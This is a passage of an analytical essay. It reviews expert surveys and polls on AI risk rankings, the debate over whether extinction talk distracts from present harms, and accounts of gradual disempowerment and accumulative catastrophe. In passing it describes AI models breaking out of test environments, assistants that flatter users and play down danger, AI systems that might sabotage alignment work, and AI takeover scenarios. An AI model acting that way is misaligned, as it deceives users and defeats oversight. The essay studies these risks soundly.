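"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether a person misuses them or the AI acts on its own. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads by accident.

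"Competitive dynamics", the race between companies or countries, is an odd item to rank beside the others because it hurts people mainly through the unsafe systems it leads companies to release. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", according to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The list therefore partly counts the same harm twice. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both.

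Even with mitigation, the experts put the probability of five risks above 10%. They put dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and weapons and cyberattacks at 12% each, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" at 11% each. The risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with people's falls from about 17% to 9%. Two of the five risks above 10% are economic, which is some evidence against the argument that economic harm is easier to reduce because governments already know what to do. One expert explained that AI's developers are "often best positioned to capture its benefits", so the problem reinforces itself. But nobody told the experts which policies to imagine, and a risk that starts with a high probability can fall further.

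The ranking changed when the researchers showed all the experts all 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a picture of the facts) and dangerous capabilities, with 21.6% each. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality, both epistemic risks, replaced accidental false information (also epistemic) and competitive dynamics in the top five. Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list but only twentieth by severity.

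The experts agreed little on this order. Nearly three-quarters of them did not include the most popular risk in their three choices, and third place beat fourth by about one vote. The order also depended on how the researchers divided up the risks. If they had merged disinformation and loss of consensus reality, between 22% and 44% of experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many had picked both. It could easily have come first, unless the researchers had also merged weapons and dangerous capabilities, which between 27% and 48% would have chosen.

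### What counts as a catastrophe?

Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. How alarming the figure is depends on the scale.

A mean score treats the five levels as equally far apart, even though "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" harm up to a million, and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. A risk with even chances of substantial and severe harm scores 3.5. So does a risk with a 75% chance of substantial harm and a 25% chance of catastrophe, although its expected death toll could be thousands of times higher. This is how false information scored so close to dangerous capabilities, despite a much lower chance of catastrophe. If the researchers had ranked the risks by that chance alone, false information would have ranked below AI that pursues its own goals.

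The scale also implicitly values a life at $100,000, since a catastrophe begins at either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. American agencies use $10 million, a hundred times as much. At that value, a loss of $100 billion is as bad as 10,000 deaths, which is only "severe" on the scale. A worldwide average would be lower than the American figure, but probably still well above $100,000.

The implied dollar value of a death also changes between levels. Substantial harm ranges from 1 to 99 deaths or from $1 million to $100 million, so one death is equivalent to about $1 million. At the top of the severe level, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

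The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The final version describes a loss of $100 billion as "economic collapse", but the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of that size would be far from a collapse. An expert who relied on the description would have given a much lower probability than one who relied on the dollar figure.

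If experts followed the dollar threshold for a catastrophe, economic risks were easier to rate as catastrophic. Displacing about 670,000 workers, or 0.4% of the American workforce, would reach it if each lost $150,000 over the rest of their career. False or malicious content would have to cause something like a civil war or a general inability to tell what is true. The scale has no threshold for cultural loss, because none of its ten areas of harm covers languages, skills or variety. Only one of the 24 risks mentions culture becoming more uniform, and it combines this with damage to the livelihoods of creative workers.

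The scale's top level includes both an "existential threat to humanity" and anything that kills more than a million people. Covid-19 and human extinction would therefore get the same score, even though the argument for putting extinction first depends on the difference between them.

Even a small chance of extinction within that top level could change the ranking. Suppose the experts are right that dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that 999 in every 1,000 such catastrophes would kill two million people while the remaining one would kill all 8.2 billion. The smaller catastrophes would account for about 430,000 expected deaths, and extinction for about 1.8 million. Nobody asked the experts how they would divide the top level, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would put extinction first.

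The five-year limit leaves out later harms. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2032 or 2033, as Greenblatt does, could think it very dangerous and still give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030. The slow loss of a language would hardly show by then either.

### How much does the order depend on who answered?

The order of the top five risks means very little, because their scores differ by only 0.05 points and partly different groups of experts gave them. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, so even the first and fifth risks have overlapping intervals. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm. People who specialise in a risk may also worry about it most, which could raise some scores more than others.

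Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Of the respondents who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, two were from Africa, and three were from Latin America and the Caribbean. A panel with more people from countries that depend on call centres, or that have many small languages, might have ranked the risks differently.

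The participants were also specialists without a tested forecasting record, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance that AI kills more than 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. That threshold is 800 times a million deaths, so the two sets of figures may not conflict.

The risks can overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. A single AI-assisted attack on the banking system, for example, could count as a cyberattack, a security failure and a dangerous capability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

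Some of the answers are out of date. One expert thought leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by themselves by 2030. Time horizons have since reached 27 hours, and at the pace METR measured, they would pass 80 hours by about May 2027. The experts also answered before AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026, and they might now give higher figures for dangerous capabilities.

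### What did voters and researchers think in 2023?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an older survey, from October 2023, in which 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters answered the same questions about 18 scenarios. They rated how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two and how much it would affect society, using a separate slider for each rating.

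Both groups thought that existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic harm or a loss of privacy, but would do more damage. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about priorities, because ranking the risks by likelihood puts privacy near the top, while ranking them by severity puts extinction there.

Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than researchers did. They were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Voters who thought misuse was likely also tended to think political and economic harms were likely, while researchers treated these risks as more independent. That could mean voters expect one harm to lead to another, or that some voters are pessimistic in general.

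Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". This doesn't follow from the survey answers, because people can find two risks equally worrying even if the same money would do ten times as much good against one of them. The survey's impact slider also stopped at "catastrophic", the same ceiling as in the Delphi study. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed took part, so it is hard to say whom the respondents represent.

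### Is AI the fifth-biggest risk or the thirtieth?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with other global risks. More than 1,300 people rated 33 risks, and "adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over the next two years but 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, an epistemic harm, second on its two-year list of risks and fourth on its longer-term list. Inequality, an economic harm, was seventh on both. AI itself ranked below misinformation and disinformation on both lists and was close to the bottom of the two-year list.

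But these categories overlap. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either consider AI's harms distant or include them in other risks, such as misinformation and war. Someone afraid of deepfakes might give misinformation a high score and AI a low one. The AI category also combines harms ranging from job losses to extinction, so its rise to fifth place doesn't show which of those harms people expect to get worse.

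### What worries the public most?

Pollsters mostly ask about one risk at a time. Gallup found in 2026 that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, and Quinnipiac University found in September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures can't be used to rank the two risks because they measure different things. Gallup asked what people expect to happen, and someone can expect job losses without being very troubled by them. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival while thinking extinction very unlikely.

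People's worries about the country can differ a lot from their worries about themselves. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. That is about a third of the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, although Saad's question covers all technology and only employed people.

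When a poll makes people choose their biggest concern, the results depend on the options it offers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. More than half therefore chose electricity problems, which are not existential, economic or epistemic risks in the usual sense. If the pollster had left those options out, job losses might have come first.

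Other questions produce still other orders:

- When Fox News asked what AI helps or hurts, 63% of voters said it hurts privacy, 56% said it hurts job creation and 42% said it hurts the national economy. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports these results from April.
- When voters described their worries in their own words, the erosion of truth was the second most common theme and the decline of human skills and critical thinking was the third, according to Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*.
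- When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked early in 2026 about films, music and other creative arts, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years and 22% a positive one.

The open-ended question is the most useful of these for epistemic and cultural risk, because respondents came up with the answers themselves. People seem to worry about losing skills even when pollsters don't mention it.

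Small differences in the answer options can also change the result. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and only 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

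Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because online polls that anyone can join can give very inaccurate results. In one such poll, a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited the voters they surveyed through an online platform for paid participants. They weighted the answers to match the electorate, but weighting can't correct for people who answer without reading the questions.

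Answers from different groups to different questions give fairly good evidence that people worry more about misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. Experts in the Delphi study named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk. Voters in 2023 were especially worried about misuse, and in September 2026 most Americans were more afraid of people using AI to do harm than of AI agents acting by themselves. The pattern may be partly because a terrorist is much easier to imagine than a machine with goals of its own.

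### What could a better survey settle?

Surveys show that AI experts worry about more than extinction, and that the public does not dismiss extinction as science fiction. The experts in the Delphi study put concentrated power and false information close to weapons as risks.

Polls can also show a government what voters would accept, and a politician can act on that without knowing which risk frightens voters most. According to Quinnipiac University, 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

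It is hard to decide from these rankings where to spend the next billion dollars, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much any particular policy would reduce a risk or what it would cost. They recommend a separate study of this. The experts might rank weapons above unemployment but still think that a billion dollars would do more good if spent on unemployed workers.

A future survey could fix several of these problems at fairly low cost. Every expert could rate the same short list of risks, so that differences in scores would not depend on who rated which risk. The researchers could ask for deaths and financial losses separately and let readers set their own dollar value for a life. They could also divide the top severity level into a million deaths, a hundred million, most of humanity and extinction, and ask how much each risk would fall if governments spent another billion dollars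 on reducing it. The experts would still be guessing, but about the quantities a ranking depends on.

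## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The surveys show that the same person can worry about jobs, false information and extinction. But news space and legislative time are limited, so critics argue that warnings about extinction leave less attention for the harms AI is already causing. This argument became common in 2023, after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year in which the editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

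Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction mean at least four different things. Some think it changes what the public worries about. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that people should worry about an apocalypse, but the focus on it "is stealing all the attention" from matters such as AI's effect on jobs (Mills, 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*).

Others object to where the money and staff go. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, complains that believers in long-term risks receive "outsized resources". Its example is the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research.

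A third worry is about regulation. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

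Finally, extinction talk might serve AI companies. Loi and colleagues call extinction a convenient risk for these companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a decade of extinction warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful by persuading investors that the technology must be very capable. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that many people at these companies sincerely believe the warnings, so he is criticizing the warnings' effect rather than anyone's motives.

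Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that arguments like these need two premises. Extinction talk must cause something, such as more investment in AI, and that effect must then leave present harms with less attention. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but critics of extinction talk could accept this test too. Each version of the claim has to establish something different:

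| Version | What extinction talk would have to cause |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms |
| Money and talent | Funders and researchers leave work on present harms, or never start it |
| Regulation | Legislators pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms |
| Company interests | Companies gain money or influence, and present harms get less attention as a result |

### Do people worry less about present harms?

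Only the claim about public concern has been tested directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

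Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
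| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result in the table that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance. A simple average of that result and the June result gives a fall of about 0.16 points out of ten. Extinction headlines might therefore make present harms seem slightly less serious, but a large effect is unlikely. Participants in the June experiment also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

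These experiments can't show what happens when attention is limited. Participants gave each risk its own rating, so they could raise one without lowering another. The control group read nothing about AI, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace a story about jobs. Reading five headlines may also affect people differently from years of coverage. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

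### What do the news media cover?

Extinction does not appear to have taken over news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used GPT-4o to list and sort the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one harm, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk, while about 25% mentioned economic harm, 18.5% deception and manipulation, and 13% discrimination and bias. Existential risk came up least often in Africa, where harms to society, such as job losses and election misinformation, came up most.

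The exact shares are uncertain. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against human coders, it had put about 15% of the harms into a plainly wrong category, and such errors can easily distort the share of a small category. But economic harm appeared in more than three times as many articles as existential risk, so the errors would have to be very uneven to change which was more common. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that American outlets paid little attention to AI safety failures, while about a fifth of articles in both left- and right-leaning outlets covered misinformation.

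Both the experiments and the larger count of articles ended in 2024, about two years before Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether Mollick is right about the autumn of 2026. Researchers could find out by counting stories about AI and jobs in the weeks before and after the resignation, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Where do the money and the people go?

Donors appear to spend more on AI safety than on present harms. The rough figures for safety in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Most of the 2025 money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as safety, and *AI safety philanthropic capital* implies a 2025 total of about $220 million under a strict definition.

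The largest comparable pledge for present harms is probably Humanity AI, through which ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Its shared fund has started slowly. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the fund awarded $8 million in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call. The member foundations also make their own grants.

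This gap doesn't show that funding AI safety reduced funding for anything else. The two sets of donors hardly overlap. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and supports about a dozen causes, so if it stopped funding AI safety, the money might go to another of those causes rather than to research on biased hiring software. The totals also leave out governments, universities and companies, which may divide their money differently. To test the claim, someone would have to find funders who cut their grants for present harms and ask them why, and there seems to be no such study.

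The evidence that talk of extinction draws talent away from present harms is weaker still. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Without the programme, some of them might have studied algorithmic discrimination, but others would have built AI products or worked outside AI.

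Loi and colleagues also argue, without relying on funding data, that the two camps can't work together as equals, because people who count a nearly endless number of future lives will always rank extinction above present harms. They are right about people who reason this way. But many people worry about extinction mainly for the sake of those alive now, and Jones's model shows that this concern leaves plenty of money for other things.

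### Have legislators neglected present harms?

American states introduced fewer than 200 bills on AI in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Few of them were about extinction. In a separate count for 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* classified 2.9% of bills as dealing with the most advanced models and 5.4% with AI safety, compared with 9.6% for employment and 11.7% for automated decisions in high-risk areas. In 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a start-up advocacy group.

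States have also set up committees to study AI before they legislate. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 committee reports they could find, most from 2023 to 2025. Eleven reports mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and eight mentioned inequality or worse jobs. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research literature used for comparison did.

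So the claim about regulation is wrong about American states, where legislators never made extinction their main concern. The numbers don't rule out the possibility that talk of extinction made laws on present harms weaker than they would otherwise have been. Nobody seems to have tested that, or measured how much time congressional hearings spend on each kind of risk.

Swoboda and colleagues find a similar pattern in more prominent decisions. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The British government's 2023 AI summit focused on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural for an international meeting. They compare it to climate summits, which spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution.

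The clearest example of a trade-off is also from Britain, the decision that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. An institute with a fixed staff can't study everything. But this one does study crime, a present harm, and the government's main aim at the time was economic growth, so talk of extinction is not an obvious cause of the decision.

### Do the warnings help AI companies?

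Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction became much more common. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, because it showed investors that they could make money from AI and showed researchers how fast AI was improving. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

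That comparison is only partly convincing, because a cigarette doesn't become more attractive to investors when it is more dangerous, while a warning that AI may soon outthink everyone also implies that AI will be extremely useful. Marcus's claim is plausible, but he offers no evidence that investment rises after prominent warnings. One could check this by comparing the dates of warnings with funding rounds and share prices, although other news about AI would make the results hard to interpret.

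Companies might also prefer laws about distant catastrophes to laws about what their products do now. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law on catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Engine. But OpenAI had opposed similar efforts earlier, and the law requires outside audits from 2028, so the endorsement doesn't look like an attempt to use talk of extinction to escape regulation.

Even if the warnings do enrich AI companies, that doesn't show that the warnings distract from present harms. Some of the extra money could pay for work on those harms, though it could also make them worse by letting companies release unreliable products to more people. Marcus also worries that the warnings have helped to concentrate power. If they have, that concentration would be an economic harm however much attention it received.

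### Which warnings make people act?

People can read about a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

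Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk had the lowest score overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand rules on AI, so they have a reason to find out which messages work. But an earlier Seismic survey had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the test also confirmed Seismic's own advice. With only three messages per theme, the wording of each one also affects the theme's score. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health.

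The test also measured what people said would move them, and they may act differently. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but seldom saw jobs as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

These results make it hard to believe that the subject of extinction keeps people from thinking about anything else. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take extinction seriously, recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. That could work for independent audits or legal liability, which can cover many kinds of harm. It would work less well if voters got a law on children's chatbots and then lost interest, because such a law would do little to keep a dangerous model under control.

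### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

People who worry most about extinction sometimes make the opposite complaint, that bias, deepfakes and job losses take up attention that should go to survival. This claim has to meet the same standard.

It has somewhat better evidence on media coverage and state legislation, where present harms receive far more attention. Its evidence on philanthropy is weaker. Coefficient Giving complains that donors spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety, but climate change is not a harm from AI, and AI safety seems to receive more than its closest rivals.

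Causation is as uncertain here as it is for the original claim. The state committees may have ignored AI with its own goals because they found it implausible or thought it was a job for the federal government. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic risks despite all the bills on other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines about present harms, which is the right design for testing whether such headlines reduce public concern about extinction, but their paper concentrates on the effects of the extinction headlines.

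Both complaints also depend on the ranking they are meant to support. If a researcher moves from studying biased hiring software to studying how to keep AI under control, that is a distraction only if the earlier work would have done more good. Someone who thinks extinction is likely and preventable will call the same move progress. So evidence that attention had shifted would not show whether the shift was a mistake.

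## Can economic and epistemic harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

If job losses, false information or concentrated wealth make an existential catastrophe more likely, then work on them also reduces existential risk. That would affect decisions such as whether to move a researcher from biased hiring software to AI control. Four papers argue that smaller harms could make such a catastrophe more likely, and each describes a different way this could happen.

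### Four routes from smaller harms to catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the most modest claim, that AI worsens existential risks from other sources. It borrows the term "existential risk factor" from Toby Ord, meaning something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push them to develop deadlier weapons. AI no more capable than that of 2022 could also be a risk factor. Algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make the next pandemic worse, and an AI race between nuclear powers could raise the chance of a first strike.

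*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

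*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines a slow loss of human influence that requires no triggering event. People lose influence because AI takes over the work that gave it to them.

The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes several AI harms that together do more damage than they would separately. They do this mainly by weakening society's ability to respond:

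- Inequality can turn ambitious people who feel shut out of the elite against the government.
- Frequent cyberattacks can use up money and staff, much as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy private treatment and live in gated communities, so they have less reason to fix the problems.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

A society weakened by economic and epistemic harms might fall under a lasting dictatorship or hand most of its decisions to AI. It might also fail to stop an AI takeover that a stronger society would have defeated.

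| Account | What the smaller harms do | How the catastrophe comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | Make other existential risks worse | Nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or uncontrolled AI |
| Accumulative risk | Weaken connected systems, such as markets and governments | A trigger causes a permanent collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Remove society's need for people | People lose influence without any single decisive event |
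| Polycrisis | Make each other worse and weaken society's response | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control or AI takeover |

### How would gradual disempowerment work?

People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind of influence may matter more, which is that these systems can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is now about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. The argument goes as follows:

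1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't.
2. People earn less of the national income, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. The state gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from taxes on wages. It then loses less by neglecting its citizens' education and rights.
4. AI also replaces officials, police and soldiers, who could have refused to carry out an order. It may detect protests before they grow.
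5. AI produces and spreads more of the culture. Harmful ideas used to have a natural limit, because communities that adopted them tended to fail. AI systems could keep spreading an idea however badly its human believers fared.

Losses in one system make the others harder to defend. For example, companies can spend their new profits on lobbying and on advertising that makes the change seem normal. Even a good remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but instead depend heavily on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

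People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and human incomes double. If people earned all the income at the start, they now earn a fifth, and the rest goes to purposes they don't choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

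This could happen even if every AI system obeyed people. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, imagines a company board that overrules its AI and watches the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, says that AI will probably compete as part of a team before it competes with people directly. A manager who lets an AI assistant make the judgements may get more done than one who thinks them through, even if the results reflect the manager's own values less well.

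Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and then dies out, with most of that risk in the 2030s. This is one person's judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own.

### How much can an indirect effect add?

If the chance of catastrophe is $p$ each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

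Suppose the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from all causes is 0.2%, and weakened institutions raise it to 0.3%. Over 50 years, the total chance rises from 9.5% to 13.9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a small yearly change like this can add 4.4 percentage points, about as much as a new direct risk of 4–5% would.

The result depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. If institutions recover after ten years and the yearly chance returns to 0.2%, the 50-year total is 10.4%, so recovery removes about four-fifths of the added risk.

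Interactions between harms also affect how much a remedy helps. Suppose unemployment or disinformation alone would raise the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.22%, but together they would raise it to 0.3%. Solving either problem would then lower the chance to 0.22%, removing 80% of the increase, and solving the other would remove the remaining 20%. Advocates of each cause could honestly claim 80% of the benefit, so a government that added up their claims would count some of it twice.

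Economic harm could easily matter more for the ranking through its effect on extinction risk than through its direct damage. At the value of life that Jones uses, a 1% risk of extinction costs Americans $34 trillion, while the earlier estimate of earnings lost to AI was $2.2 trillion. If the job losses also raised the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points, that indirect cost would exceed the lost earnings. The rank of economic harm may therefore depend mostly on how much job losses raise the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured.

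### Would societies recover?

Past societies have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years. Similarly, the 2040 scenario explains how blackouts could lead to war, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

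In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only feedback that makes things worse. People also resist, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might absorb job losses better, so a loss of influence that is both global and permanent seems less likely.

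The examples of resistance only partly support this objection. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. Jedlička also expects resistance to produce serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. That conflict would interrupt the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but if it turned violent, it could itself be an existential risk factor. Differences between countries might not last either, since a country that limits AI could lose wealth and military power to one that doesn't.

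Another objection, from the forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that slow harms give people time to understand them and respond, perhaps with AI's help. A sudden takeover would not, so the essay recommends working on preventing takeover first. People have responded to some slow problems better than others. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades after scientists warned about them. Replacing workers with AI looks more like the carbon dioxide case, because each company gains by doing it and the losses fall mostly on other people. People would also have less power to respond the longer they waited.

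### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The same essay's stronger objection is that some people would remain in charge. If AI does all the work, the income goes to its human owners. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. The result would be an extreme concentration of power among people. The essay guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

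Kulveit and colleagues note that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs, which is one reason to doubt that owners are safe. But the entrepreneurs were people who could own factories, so the comparison works only if AI systems come to control property in a similar way. The essay is right that competition alone doesn't explain why owners would let them.

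The essay describes a version its author finds more convincing, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete and customers increasingly choose assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. People who insist on honest AI fall behind. The experiments on flattery make it believable that customers would choose flattering assistants, since participants preferred the chatbots that took their side.

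This future also depends on AI being somewhat misaligned but not actively working against people, and that state may not last. Companies could assign millions of AI systems to work on aligning AI. If those systems were good enough at it, later models would serve people better, but if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

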